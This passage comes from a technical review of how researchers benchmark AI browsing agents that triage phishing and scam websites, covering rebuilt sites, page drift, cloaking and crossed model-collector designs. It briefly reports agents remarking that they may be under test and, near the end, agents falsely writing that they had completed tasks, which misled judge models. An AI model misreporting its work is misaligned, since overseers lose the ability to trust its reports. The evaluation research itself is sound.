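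The team built each local site from the corresponding real pages. Each site has a set of states, a list of allowed actions and rules for which state follows each action. On a site like the voicemail page, the notice would be one state and the login form another, and the tap would lead from the first to the second. The site returns to its starting state for the next run.

Liu and colleagues kept the original content, layout and redirects where possible. They used local substitutes for payments, account operations, personal identities and contact with outside parties, and cut the sites off from the internet. Of the 600 sites, 595 can reproduce the results of clicks, but only 333 can reproduce behaviour that depends on the site's current state, which matters for gates that take several steps, such as a support chat.

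An agent has 30 actions and 600 seconds to investigate a site, and it can finish early by submitting a valid report. It receives general guidance about the kinds of interaction to try, but no page-specific targets or expected conclusions. When the investigation ends, the benchmark freezes the trace. The same model then makes its decision from that trace, without reopening the browser, and cites the steps that support it.

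The sites run under random local addresses, and the agent never sees the original domain, so it cannot recognise a notorious address or look up its reputation. Hiding the domain also removes legitimate evidence. Under a random address, a logo matcher such as Phishpedia would classify even PayPal's genuine login page as an imitation. The benchmark is therefore better for comparing agents with one another than with logo matchers.

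Local sites also make some failures easier to interpret. Across the ten models, 31.9% of runs failed during execution, before the agent reached the reporting stage. Since the sites were local, takedowns and blocking by the original servers can't explain these failures. The rate ranged from 4.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 57.7% for Doubao Seed 2.0 on the same 600 sites, which suggests that the models account for many of the failures. The browser software or defects in some of the rebuilt sites may also have contributed.

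### How ScamWorld's builders filled the gaps

Wu and colleagues invented more of the material in ScamWorld. They began with 88,009 web addresses reported as scams and added candidates from six public collections. They recovered 9,152 complete pages from the reported addresses, nearly half through the Wayback Machine. Removing duplicates left 7,878. Two experts classified 3,416 of these by type of fraud, and a third settled their disagreements. An annotator then selected representative sites, taking only one from each template or campaign.

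The final 363 scam sites cover 26 languages and 16 scenarios, such as online shopping and investment. For languages with no suitable reported scam, the team adapted scams reported elsewhere. It also built 53 legitimate sites by the same procedure, so an agent that refuses every task would not score well.

The recovered pages rarely supported a complete task. Some had a landing page but no checkout, and others lacked images or working buttons. Wu and colleagues added the missing pages with a coding assistant and the missing images with an image generator, then reviewed the code and design changes by hand. They tested each site manually and ran an agent through it to find broken steps. The rebuilt sites don't run the original scripts or process real payments.

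The most important addition was evidence of the fraud. Many scams become obvious only after the victim has paid, for instance when the goods never arrive. To judge an agent fairly, the researchers wanted a visible warning sign before the final harmful step. For example, the text on a rental site states that a deposit paid to a private owner won't count towards the rent. About half of the scam sites already contained at least part of their decisive warning sign. The researchers added one to the rest, based on documented cases of the same kind of fraud.

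This works well for testing whether an agent acts on a warning it can see. Triage is often harder, because a fake shop may look normal right up to the payment, and the correct conclusion may be that its pages don't provide enough evidence. A high score on ScamWorld may therefore not carry over to the open web. Wu and colleagues list the deliberately exposed warning signs as one of the limits on generalising their results.

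The added warnings can't explain all of the agents' success. Agents on an errand stopped and warned the user in 1,700 episodes, and in 817 of these they did so before any of the decisive evidence had appeared on screen. But other features of the rebuilt sites may have helped them, because some kinds of false reassurance, such as invented reviews and borrowed security seals, appear only on the scam sites. When the researchers removed these signals, detection fell by five percentage points, though the drop was not statistically conclusive.

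The agents in that experiment were running errands. In a separate analysis, the researchers asked agents directly whether a site was a scam, which is closer to triage. Every model cited a fake trust signal on nearly all the scam sites, but named the method of fraud on only a third to a half of them. The test would be harder if the legitimate sites had genuine reviews and seals that looked similar. Scoring sites with an original warning sign separately from those with an added one would show how much the additions matter.

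Some agents also said that they might be in a test. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 70% of its episodes. Removing every episode with such a comment changed no model's deception or detection rate by more than eight percentage points, and Wu and colleagues conclude that these suspicions did not cause their main results. Eight points is still considerable when deception rates range from 11% to 35%.

WARC-Bench gives another reason for caution about synthetic pages. On its development tasks, GPT-5 succeeded 73% of the time on synthetic websites and 62% on recordings of real ones. Srivastava and colleagues cite this general pattern as a reason to include real websites in such tests. The synthetic and recorded sites also had different tasks, so the use of synthetic pages may not explain the whole gap.

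### One model on live pages and on snapshots

FraudSMSWalker shows how much the environment can change a model's apparent behaviour. In its live mode, an agent browses the current website through a tool that hides the site's address. In its snapshot mode, the agent opens a simplified local page built from the original's title, visible text and form details, such as whether there is a password field. Zhou and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-Plus, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on all 699 cases in both modes.

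| Qwen3.6-Plus, addresses hidden | Live pages | Sanitized snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud recall | 84.0% | 29.8% |
| Benign recall | 21.0% | 83.1% |
| Accuracy | 50.9% | 57.8% |
| Share of all cases flagged as fraud | 81% | 23% |

The model flagged cases as fraudulent much more often on live pages than on snapshots, but it was slightly worse at telling fraudulent cases from harmless ones. On live pages, it flagged 84% of the fraudulent cases and 79% of the harmless ones, a difference of 5 percentage points. On snapshots, it flagged 30% and 17%, a difference of 13 points. The 54-point increase in fraud recall on live pages is therefore weak evidence that browsing the real site helps. Zhou and colleagues also warn that scores from the two settings are not directly comparable.

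Failed page loads, which are known to cause false alarms on this benchmark, are one possible explanation. Treating an unavailable page as evidence of fraud would raise fraud recall and lower benign recall, which matches the results.

The simplified snapshots could also produce the same pattern. They lack much of the original page's appearance and anything behind a gate, so the model may have seen too little to suspect fraud and answered "benign" by default.

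Drift alone is a weaker explanation. Any scam pages that had gone offline or become harmless by the time of the live test should have lowered fraud recall on the live web. Drift could have raised recall only if the model also flagged the replacement pages as suspicious.

The snapshot mode also can't be used to measure what clicking adds, because the local page has nothing further to uncover. When Qwen received the same simplified evidence as plain text, its accuracy was 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.8% it reached with a browser. An evaluator could distinguish between the explanations by saving each live page when the agent opens it, building the snapshot from that copy, and scoring runs with failed page loads separately.

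## Pages that change, vanish or block the visitor

Failed page loads can occur in any test on live sites, and they may have distorted the scores on FraudSMSWalker's live pages. Suppose a feed lists the fake voicemail page in the morning, and an evaluator sends two systems to it during the day. There are five common reasons a system might never see the notice and its prompt.

| State of the page | What the visitor receives | How it can distort a comparison |
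|---|---|---|
| Dead | No response, or a genuine "not found" error | The system that visits later has more failures |
| Replaced | A suspension notice, a parked domain or other harmless content | A correct "harmless" verdict counts as a miss |
| Late-loading | A blank page or an animation, and the real page some seconds later | A system that captures the page at once loses to one that stays |
| Blocked | An error or an endless challenge, although a victim would get the page | The system that looks more like a scanner has more failures |
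| Cloaked | Harmless content, although a victim would get the phishing page | A verdict that fits the page received counts as a miss |

A dead or replaced page is unavailable to every visitor, so it gives one system an advantage over another mainly when the two visit at different times. Blocking and cloaking depend on the visitor, so one system can lose a page that the other sees at the same moment.

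A single visit often can't show whether a page has changed, vanished or blocked the visitor. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (Ousat, Tofighi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,300 phishing kits that were in use between 2020 and 2023. Of these, 46% refused visitors from listed network addresses, 24% looked up the visitor's internet provider and refused certain ones, and about 22% had no evasion at all. One kit rejected any provider with "University" in its name, so researchers on a campus network would not have seen its phishing page. Another kit, which imitated Bank of America, sent unwanted visitors a false "404 Not Found" message, so a 404 error doesn't prove that a site is dead. Newer kits may differ from the ones in this study.

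### How many pages a live test loses

Large phishing feeds yield far fewer usable pages than addresses. Between July 2021 and July 2023, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, which pools reports from security companies, banks and internet providers, listed 15.7 million phishing addresses. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) sent an automated Chrome browser to these addresses and reached only 6.1 million. They then discarded error pages and small groups of screenshots, which left 2.2 million pages, or 14% of the addresses reported.

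Ji and colleagues couldn't reach 61.1% of the addresses, which they attribute to server shutdowns and network errors. Zhang and colleagues cite the same figure as an example of "false downtime", in which a live site appears dead because it is hiding from scanners. Ji and colleagues didn't compare their failed visits with visits from an ordinary person's browser, so their study can't support that interpretation. Some of the sites were probably hiding, but nobody knows how many.

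Many sites disappear quickly. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) visited 286,237 addresses from the same working group every 30 minutes. The median site lasted 5.5 hours after detection, but the mean was 54 hours because a minority survived for weeks. The median was 1.8 hours for sites imitating the US Postal Service and 8.7 hours for those imitating Facebook.

Phishing pages are so short-lived that a delay in visiting them can look like a difference in ability. Suppose two systems flag every live phishing page they visit, but one visits each site as soon as it is listed and the other 5.5 hours later. If dead pages count as misses, the first has a recall of 100% and the second about 50%.

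Lee and colleagues found that 42% of sites failed at least once, and that 3.2% came back after three failures in a row. Among some 90,000 domains whose final errors they classified, 67% had a name that no longer led to any server, 27% returned "page not found" and 5% timed out. A name that leads to no server is fairly good evidence that the site is gone for everyone, but "page not found" errors and timeouts could also come from a site that had detected the crawler.

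About a quarter of the sites changed their appearance at least once. Sites that changed more than 100 times had a median life of 17 days, compared with less than two hours for sites that changed once. Lee and colleagues conclude that changing a page helps it evade detection, though a site that survives longer also has more time to change. A site that has changed can still be malicious even though it no longer matches the snapshot a labeller stored.

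Later data from Japan show even higher failure rates. Chiba, Nakano and Koide (2026), in *PhishLumos*, studied 6,020 phishing addresses that human analysts verified for the country's national incident response team between January 2023 and March 2025. Automated services could not retrieve the phishing content for 77.0% of them because of cloaking or access errors. The researchers attribute 38.8% of these failures to cloaking or deceptive redirects and 37.6% to pages that were inaccessible or blocked the scanner. The rest returned ambiguous content. The failure rate rose from 48.7% in 2023 to 95.4% in 2024, and reached 100% for the campaigns seen in early 2025.

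Chiba and colleagues retrieved the pages through scanning services such as urlscan.io, which attackers can learn to recognise, and counted dead pages as failures. A full desktop browser that visited promptly might have seen many more of the pages, so these rates don't mean that nearly all phishing sites now defeat browsing agents.

Their results do show how much a detector depends on access to a site's content. They grouped the addresses into 103 campaigns and tested Phishpedia, the logo matcher, on each. Its recall was 83% on the 18 campaigns whose content the scanners could retrieve and 1% on the other 85, which would be about 16% overall. The proportion of inaccessible sites in a test can therefore affect an older detector's score more than any improvement to the detector.

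### How 1,000 links became 708

TraceScope's main test began with 1,000 links, 531 of them phishing and 469 harmless. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many links their error filter had already removed. From the 1,000, they excluded 236 links whose content somebody had removed, suspended or replaced, and 56 whose snapshot showed only a loading screen. (Their text gives the first number as 235, but only 236 fits the final total.)

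| | Phishing | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable links | 531 | 469 | 1,000 |
| Removed | 290 | 2 | 292 |
| Scored | 241 | 467 | 708 |

The exclusions removed 55% of the phishing candidates and less than 1% of the harmless links. Zhang and colleagues call the exclusions symmetric, in that all four systems lost the same links. But the remaining phishing sites were a highly selected group. Each was listed as online in PhishTank, returned no error, still showed its malicious content when tested, and loaded promptly.

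The exclusions also lowered the prevalence from 53% to 34%. Losing those pages therefore produced the resemblance to a triage queue that Zhang and colleagues see in the 34% figure.

Long-lived sites are more likely to remain in such a sample. The test issued one link every five minutes, so 1,000 links took about three and a half days. Unless the team kept refreshing its list from PhishTank, many links would have been days old by the time the test reached them, which could explain much of the drift. Long-lived sites may also be easier to look up. In the study by Lee and colleagues, sites that eventually appeared on Google's Safe Browsing blocklist had a median life of 7.9 hours, compared with 2.7 hours for the others.

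Some of the 236 "replaced" pages may have been cloaked, since both kinds show harmless content. The paper doesn't specify which browser the team used to decide that the phishing content had gone. If it was the baselines' browser, excluding cloaked pages would understate TraceScope's advantage, because TraceScope might have loaded the phishing content. Excluding them would raise TraceScope's recall if the team used TraceScope's own browser, because it had loaded only the harmless content.

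The effect of removing the 56 late-loading pages is clearer. Only two harmless links were removed for any reason, so at least 54 of these pages were phishing candidates. The static baselines would have received a picture of a loading screen and would probably have missed nearly all of them. PhishVLM, the baseline with the highest recall, found 25% of the phishing sites in the final set. With 54 more misses, its recall would have fallen to about 21%. If TraceScope had caught the late-loading pages at its usual rate of 78%, its lead over PhishVLM would have grown from 52 percentage points to 57.

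The exclusion therefore keeps the baselines from being penalized for pages that load late. This is reasonable in a test of interaction, because these pages only require waiting, and a static system can wait ten seconds as easily as an agent can. Giving every system a snapshot of the fully loaded page would have been better still, because it would have kept the 56 links in the test.

### The 18 blocked sites in TraceScope's pilot

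Zhang and colleagues faced the same problem in their two-week pilot, where 40 of the 111 links were already dead when TraceScope visited. Of the 71 live sites, 46 were phishing and 25 were harmless. Eighteen of the 71 blocked the baselines' browser, and Zhang and colleagues report results both for the 53 sites that every system could open and for all 71.

| | Precision, 53 sites | Recall, 53 sites | Precision, 71 sites | Recall, 71 sites |
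|---|---|---|---|---|
| TraceScope | 1.0000 | 0.6765 | 0.9375 | 0.6522 |
| PhishIntention | 1.0000 | 0.1471 | 0.4545 | 0.1087 |
| Phishpedia | 1.0000 | 0.0882 | 0.3333 | 0.0652 |
| PhishVLM | 0.8000 | 0.1176 | 0.3636 | 0.0870 |

The paper doesn't give the underlying counts, but they can be inferred from these figures:

1. On the 53 accessible sites, the four recalls equal 23, 5, 3 and 4 out of 34. There were therefore 34 phishing sites and 19 harmless ones in this group, which leaves 12 phishing and 6 harmless sites among the 18 that were blocked.
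2. On all 71 sites, PhishIntention's recall equals 5/46. It still has only five correct detections, so it was charged with a miss on all 12 blocked phishing sites.
3. Its precision on all 71 sites equals 5/11, which means six false alarms. It had none on the accessible sites, so all six must come from the six blocked harmless sites.
4. The other baselines follow the same pattern. Phishpedia goes from no false alarms to six, and PhishVLM from one to seven, while neither gains a correct detection.

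Each baseline was therefore marked wrong on all 18 sites it couldn't open. This doesn't match the paper's explanation that the baselines "effectively treated them as benign or non-existent". A system that treats a site it can't open as benign misses the phishing sites but correctly clears the harmless ones, so its precision doesn't fall.

A scoring rule that counts every blocked visit as an error is a much more likely explanation for the drop in precision than the one Zhang and colleagues give, which is that partly loaded pages misled the detectors. Their explanation is possible, but it would require each of the three detectors to have flagged all six harmless sites and none of the 12 phishing sites. If a detector flagged six of the 18 sites at random, the chance of picking exactly the harmless ones would be 1 in 18,564.

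The choice of rule matters a great deal for the baselines' scores, as PhishIntention's results show.

| Treatment of the 18 blocked sites | Precision | Recall | Benign recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All counted as errors (the published figures) | 5/11 = 45% | 5/46 = 11% | 19/25 = 76% |
| All counted as cleared | 5/5 = 100% | 5/46 = 11% | 25/25 = 100% |
| All counted as flagged | 17/23 = 74% | 17/46 = 37% | 19/25 = 76% |
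| Left out | 5/5 = 100% | 5/34 = 15% | 19/19 = 100% |
| *TraceScope, all 71 sites* | *30/32 = 94%* | *30/46 = 65%* | *23/25 = 92%* |

TraceScope has much higher recall than PhishIntention under every rule. Its precision is also much higher, but only if blocked harmless sites count as false alarms. If they count as cleared, PhishIntention has higher precision, though that figure is based on only five alarms.

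Part of TraceScope's lead came from access. By the same counts, it found 25 more phishing sites than PhishIntention, 18 that both systems could open and seven that had blocked the baselines' browser. A static baseline running in TraceScope's browser might have caught some of those seven without clicking anything. Access may also have contributed to the other 18, because a cloaked site that returned a harmless page without an error would still count as accessible.

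The pilot offers little support for treating a blocked visit as a warning sign. Of the 46 phishing sites, 12 (26%) blocked the baselines' browser, as did 6 of the 25 harmless ones (24%). Zhou and colleagues saw agents mistakenly treat redirects and failed page loads as warning signs. Both of TraceScope's false alarms in the pilot were on sites that had blocked the baselines.

### Sites that recognise agents

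Popular legitimate sites also block agents. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular sites on the Tranco list with an ordinary browser and with one that differed only in identifying itself as ChatGPT-User, the name OpenAI's page-fetching tool uses. The second browser received the same page on 74% of sites, an altered page on 5% and a refusal on 21%. In a phishing test with harmless sites from Tranco, an agent that identifies itself could fail on a fifth of them. Its benign recall could then differ by about 20 percentage points depending on whether those failures count as cleared or flagged.

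A website can recognise an agent that doesn't announce itself. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, built a website with three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum) and recorded how seven browsing agents and 56 students carried them out. They trained a classifier to tell the agents from people and from one another. Its F1 was 0.82 when it used only technical details of the browser, because several agents shared the same details, and above 0.99 when it used typing, scrolling and mouse behaviour.

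When the classifier used both kinds of information, its performance levelled off after about a minute of activity, early enough for a site to block the agent or show it a different version of the site during the visit. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), another study on recognising web agents, notes that some websites already give detected bots misleading content.

These results show what a site could do, but current defences seem to do much less. Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself. On a task the classifier hadn't been trained on, its F1 from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Wang and colleagues didn't examine whether phishing sites use such methods.

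Even so, their findings complicate a comparison between an agent and a static baseline. Even if both use the same browser, the site can recognise the agent by how it types and scrolls, which a system that only captures the landing page doesn't do. An agent might therefore load the voicemail notice and then be refused the login form. Evaluators should record this separately from a failure to load the first page, because the agent's interaction caused the block.

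### A protocol for live visits

An evaluator can't prevent these problems, but can stop them from favouring one system and can measure how often they occur. The following steps would do most of the work:

1. Give every system, including the static baselines, the same browser, settings and type of network connection.
2. Start all the visits to a link within a few minutes of one another, in an order drawn at random for each link.
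3. Visit the link with a plain control browser before the first system and again after the last.
4. Allow every system the same time for a page to load.
5. Record every access failure separately from the verdicts, and publish the number of each kind for malicious and harmless sites.

TraceScope's main test followed part of this protocol. All four systems had to score a link before the next one was issued, which limited how much a page could change between their visits. But TraceScope and the baselines used different browsers, so the test can't separate the effect of the browser from that of clicking.

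If a system is meant to provide a better browser, the evaluator can also test it in that browser. The difference between the two runs then measures what the browser contributes.

Random order matters because one visit can affect the next. According to *PhishParrot* (2025), detectors become less accurate when visits repeatedly come from the same analysis environment or a known one, because cloaking then hides the phishing content. If the agent always went last, it would face the most cloaking. Random order spreads this disadvantage across the systems, and the evaluator can check for the effect by comparing failure rates between first and last visits.

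The control visits help to explain a failure:

| Control before | System under test | Control after | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing page | Error | Phishing page | The site blocked the system |
| Phishing page | Harmless page | Phishing page | The site cloaked its content |
| Phishing page | Error or harmless page | Same as the system | The page died or changed during the test |
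| Error | Error | Error | The site is dead, or it blocks all of these visitors |

These explanations are only probable. A temporary fault can look like a block, and a site that has detected the earlier visits may block the final control as well. In the last case in the table, a person can estimate how many links are still live by opening a random sample of them in an ordinary browser in a safe environment.

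Cloaking is harder to identify when pages vary from one visit to the next. Chen, Chen and Karray dealt with this by visiting each site with a control browser at the beginning and end of a window of one to two minutes, and with the other browsers in random order between them. They scored the difference between any two copies of a page from 0 (same text) to 1 (no text in common), and then calculated

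excess difference = difference between the system's page and the more similar control page − difference between the two control pages.

If the two control copies of a page differ by 0.10 and the system's copy differs from the closer one by 0.12, the excess is 0.02, which is probably ordinary variation. If the system's copy differs from the closer one by 0.90, the excess is 0.80, and the site has probably treated the system differently. The researchers added a third control visit at a random point in the window to learn how large the excess can be by chance, and set their thresholds so that at most 1% of sites would be flagged by chance. Without this calibration, 7.2% of sites appeared to treat visitors differently when they did not.

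Chen, Chen and Karray discarded any window in which a control visit failed, which is sensible for popular websites. In a phishing test, the same rule would remove many of the links to sites that hide their content from automated visitors, so the evaluator should keep those links and report them as unresolved.

The evaluator can then report recall in two ways. The first includes only the malicious sites that every system reached, so it compares the systems on the same pages. The second includes all the malicious sites known to be live and counts access failures as undetected, so it shows how much each system would find in practice. In the pilot, TraceScope's recall was 68% by the first measure and 65% by the second, and PhishIntention's was 15% and 11%. Runs that reach the page but end without a verdict should be counted separately, because the system failed even though the site was available.

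Results for harmless sites should also count unreached sites separately. In the pilot, PhishIntention cleared all 19 harmless sites that it could open and gave no meaningful verdict on the other six. A security team that saw "19 cleared, 0 flagged, 6 not reached" would know that an analyst still needs to check those six links, but couldn't learn this from a benign recall of 76%.

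## Comparisons that isolate the effect of interaction

An agent and an older detector that reach the same sites still differ in the model they use, the pages they see and how they choose what to click. An evaluator can change these one at a time by testing three intermediate systems.

### Five systems on the same sites

1. An older detector judges the snapshot.
2. The agent's own model judges the same snapshot.
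3. That model judges pages gathered by a fixed script. The script treats every site alike. For example, it might scroll to the bottom, click the three most prominent buttons and fill in any form with an invented identity.
4. That model judges a replay of the agent's trace, without access to the site.
5. The full agent browses the site and gives its own verdict.

If R1 to R5 are the five recalls, then

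R5 − R1 = (R2 − R1) + (R3 − R2) + (R4 − R3) + (R5 − R4).

The four differences always add up to the total gain because R2, R3 and R4 each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so cancel. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) splits a gain in the same way in *PACE*, a method for comparing teams of language models with single ones, and warns that such a sum is an accounting identity, which holds whatever caused the differences. A difference has a causal meaning only if the evaluator changed just one thing at that step.

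The figures in this table are invented.

| System | Recall | Benign recall | What the change from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Older detector, snapshot | 0.25 | 0.97 | |
| 2. Agent's model, snapshot | 0.50 | 0.93 | A different model, with a broader definition of "malicious" |
| 3. Agent's model, scripted pages | 0.62 | 0.91 | Evidence from routine clicking |
| 4. Agent's model, replayed trace | 0.78 | 0.94 | Evidence from choosing each action to suit the site |
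| 5. Full agent | 0.80 | 0.94 | Judging while still able to act |

Recall rises by 0.25, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.02 over the four steps, for a total gain of 0.55. A paper that tested only the older detector and the full agent might credit all 55 points to interaction, although 25 of them came from the model before any interaction. Benign recall changes by −0.04, −0.02, +0.03 and 0 over the same steps, for a total of −0.03. Both measures are necessary because a system can raise its recall at any step just by flagging more sites.

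A poor script makes the agent's choices look more valuable than they are. On the fake voicemail page, a simple script would probably reach the login form, because "Tap Here To Listen" is the obvious thing to click. The same script would fail on the support chat that asks for an identity number after several turns. The evaluator should write the script before seeing any results and publish it with them.

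The five systems need only two visits to each site. The first fully loaded page in the agent's trace can serve as the snapshot for systems 1 and 2, and systems 4 and 5 use the rest of the same visit. The script, system 3, needs a separate visit in the same browser at nearly the same time. Drift and cloaking can then affect only the comparisons that involve the script.

System 2 should also have the agent's instructions, checklist and verdict format. Otherwise, gains from a better prompt would look like a benefit of interaction. Access to outside lookups should match too. Nakano and colleagues ran the same language models with a single prompt and as full agents, but only the agents could search the web and check domain registrations.

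In TraceScope, the adjudicator already works from a stored trace, so systems 4 and 5 are identical and any difference between their scores would come from run-to-run variation. In an agent that uses one model for both jobs, the last difference can be positive, because the model can click again to resolve a doubt. It can also be negative, because a fresh adjudicator might notice a password form that the collector had opened and ignored. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for agents that answer questions by searching the web, found a similar failure, in which agents often retrieved a document supporting the right answer and then didn't use it.

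### Every trace to every adjudicator

The five-system comparison adds interaction only after introducing the new model, so it can't show how much interaction would have helped a weaker model. To measure that, the evaluator needs a crossed design, in which every adjudicator receives every collector's traces.

Suppose there are two collectors, a fixed script and an agent, and two adjudicators, an old language model and a new one. The model that drives the agent's browser stays the same throughout. These recalls are also invented:

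| | Old adjudicator | New adjudicator | Gain from the new adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script's traces | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Agent's traces | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Gain from the agent's collection | 0.08 | 0.16 | |

The total gain, from the script with the old model to the agent with the new one, is 0.78 − 0.40 = 0.38. Its parts are:

- Adjudicating model: (0.22 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.26.
- Collection: (0.08 + 0.16) / 2 = 0.12.
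- Joint effect: 0.30 − 0.22 = 0.08, which is also 0.16 − 0.08.

The two averages add up to 0.38. This sum already includes the joint effect, because each average contains half of it. Statisticians call the joint effect an interaction effect, but here "interaction" could be mistaken for clicking. The joint effect is positive in this example, so the two improvements reinforce each other. The new model makes better use of the agent's extra evidence than the old one does.

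Without the averaging, the estimated effect of collection depends on the order of the changes. Collection appears to add 0.16 if the evaluator upgrades the adjudicator first, but 0.08 if the evaluator changes the collector first. Both figures are correct, but the first measures the effect of collection with the upgraded adjudicator and the second with the original one. A team that already uses the new model and is deciding whether to let it browse should use 0.16.

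A larger grid needs a more general formula. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, ran five language models in five scaffolds, three times each, on 107 medical tasks. A scaffold is the program that gives a model its tools, prompts and retries, and 24 of the tasks took place in a browser. They describe each score as

score = overall mean + model effect + scaffold effect + joint effect + run-to-run variation.

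In a triage test, the collector would replace the scaffold. Each effect is a difference from an average. In the invented example, the overall mean is 0.57, and the effects are +0.13 for the new adjudicator, −0.13 for the old one, +0.06 for the agent and −0.06 for the script. The predicted value for the agent with the new adjudicator is therefore 0.57 + 0.13 + 0.06 = 0.76, and the remaining 0.02 is that cell's joint effect.

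Researchers often square these effects, add them up and report each source's share of the variance. These shares are easy to misread because squaring shrinks small effects more than large ones. In the example, collection provides 32% of the total gain but only 17% of the variance. The joint effect accounts for 2% of the variance, although it doubles the gain from the agent's collection, from 0.08 with the old model to 0.16 with the new one. Evaluators should therefore publish the recall in every cell of the grid.

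Extra adjudicators are fairly cheap because they need no new visits. In TraceScope's deployment, collection cost about $0.20 per link, while adjudication cost $0.04 for the median link.

Liu and colleagues could have run a crossed test in RiskChainBench, with each of the ten models judging traces from all ten. Each model judged only its own traces, which covers ten of the 100 possible pairings. The other 90 could help explain results like those of Claude Opus 4.8, which had the fewest failures during browsing but then produced no usable report in 36.7% of runs. If other models can reach correct verdicts from the traces of those runs, Opus collects evidence well but has trouble reporting it.

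### Fixed documents in BrowseComp-Plus

Researchers who study web search agents face a similar problem, because a wrong answer can come from poor searching or poor reasoning. In *BrowseComp-Plus*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) addressed this by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. They started with 1,266 difficult questions from an earlier benchmark, BrowseComp. A language model looked for pages that supported each answer, and 14 student annotators checked those pages and searched for missing ones. The test uses the 830 questions that passed. The collection also includes many pages that look relevant but don't contain the answer.

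Because the documents stayed the same, the researchers could change the model and the search tool separately. BM25 is a traditional keyword search, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B matches texts by meaning.

| Share of questions answered correctly | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% |
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% |

By the same arithmetic as before, the model accounts for 38.0 of the 55.5 percentage points gained, and the search tool for 17.5. The joint effect is −6.6 points, so here the two improvements partly replace each other. The better search tool added 20.8 points for GPT-4.1 and 14.2 for GPT-5, perhaps because GPT-5 could make up for a poor tool by searching more. A stronger model therefore does not necessarily gain more from extra evidence.

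Better reasoning accounts for only part of the 38 points. With the same keyword search, GPT-5 made about 23 searches per question and found 62% of the supporting documents, while GPT-4.1 made about 10 and found 16%. When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, so its main weakness in the search test was finding the evidence. The contrast was even larger for Qwen3-32B, an open model, which answered 10.4% of questions correctly when it had to search with the better tool and 83.3% when it had the documents.

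A triage evaluator can also use this last control. A skilled person works through each site, passes every gate they can, and saves a complete trace for the adjudicator to read. Suppose, in another invented example, that the new model's recall is 0.92 on the complete traces and 0.78 on the agent's. Better collection could then raise recall by up to about 14 points. The remaining 8 points would be lost to errors of judgement or to sites that the person couldn't get through either.

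The comparison with phishing is limited because a stored document has the same content for every reader, while a phishing site can respond differently to different visitors. BrowseComp-Plus also tests only whether an agent finds the right page, which is just part of what a collector does. Researchers still use it, though. *CORE* (2026) tested a new search method on the same questions and documents, and *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026) replaced the search tool with ordinary terminal commands but kept the documents unchanged.

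### Models and scaffolds in other benchmarks

Pooling the results of many published agents instead of running a crossed test can mislead, and research on coding agents shows why. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and estimated how much of the variance in ability came from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two.

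| Runs analysed | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlap | 81% | 14% | 5% |

In the full set, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, their effects can't be separated from the data alone, and the statistical method divides the effect between them largely by assumption. Bulut therefore trusts the smaller set more, although its estimates are imprecise, with an interval of 2% to 39% for the scaffold's share. Most triage agents also come with their own model and way of browsing, so pooling their published scores would have the same problem.

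In other crossed tests, the model also usually mattered more than the scaffold. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which covers many agent benchmarks, found that the range of effects across models was 5.2 times as wide as the range across scaffolds. In the medical study by Wang, Zhao and Ding, the scaffold and the joint effect together accounted for about a quarter of the variance. The scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent answered at all than in how good its answers were. If this is true of triage agents, part of a collector's apparent benefit may come from finishing more runs. An evaluator can check this by also comparing collectors on only the sites where all of them produced a usable trace.

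Averages can hide large effects in particular combinations. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with one company's scaffold, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of the problems with that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% with two others. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that scaffold type explained only 0.5% of the variance in safety results across more than 60,000 responses, but changed one model's result on one benchmark by 47.5 percentage points. Small tests can exaggerate such effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point change for GPT-4o when only the scaffold changed, but each score was based on 15 tasks, so the change amounts to four tasks.

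None of these figures estimates the value of clicking through a suspicious site. The scaffolds in the coding studies all let the model act, so the share of variance they explain reflects different ways of acting. For triage, the difference between acting and not acting also matters, and it could be larger, especially on sites with gates.

### What a replay leaves out

An adjudicator working from a replayed trace can't click any further. This limitation is most obvious when the collector missed a gate, but it also affects traces that look complete. In the search agent studied in *Bridge Evidence* (2026), each new query depended on the model's earlier reasoning and the documents it had just read. A different model would have searched for different evidence from the start. An adjudicator replaying another model's trace therefore works with evidence it didn't select, which may give an advantage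 to a model that reads its own traces.

The evaluator can gauge how much the restriction matters by asking the adjudicator to name any further action it would take before deciding. If it names one for 5% of the traces, the restriction probably has little effect, but at 40% the replay may seriously understate what the adjudicator could achieve on a live site. A low figure is only mildly reassuring, though, because the adjudicator can miss a gap in the evidence.

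Stored reasoning causes a different problem, because an adjudicator that reads it receives the collector's opinion along with the evidence. Many agents write down their thoughts as they browse, such as "this looks like a legitimate phone company". *AgentRewardBench* (2025), a study of models that judge web agents' work, describes cases where such comments misled the judge. In one, an agent opened the wrong product page but wrote that it had found the right item, and the judge accepted the claim. In another, an agent failed to apply a filter but wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the mistake.

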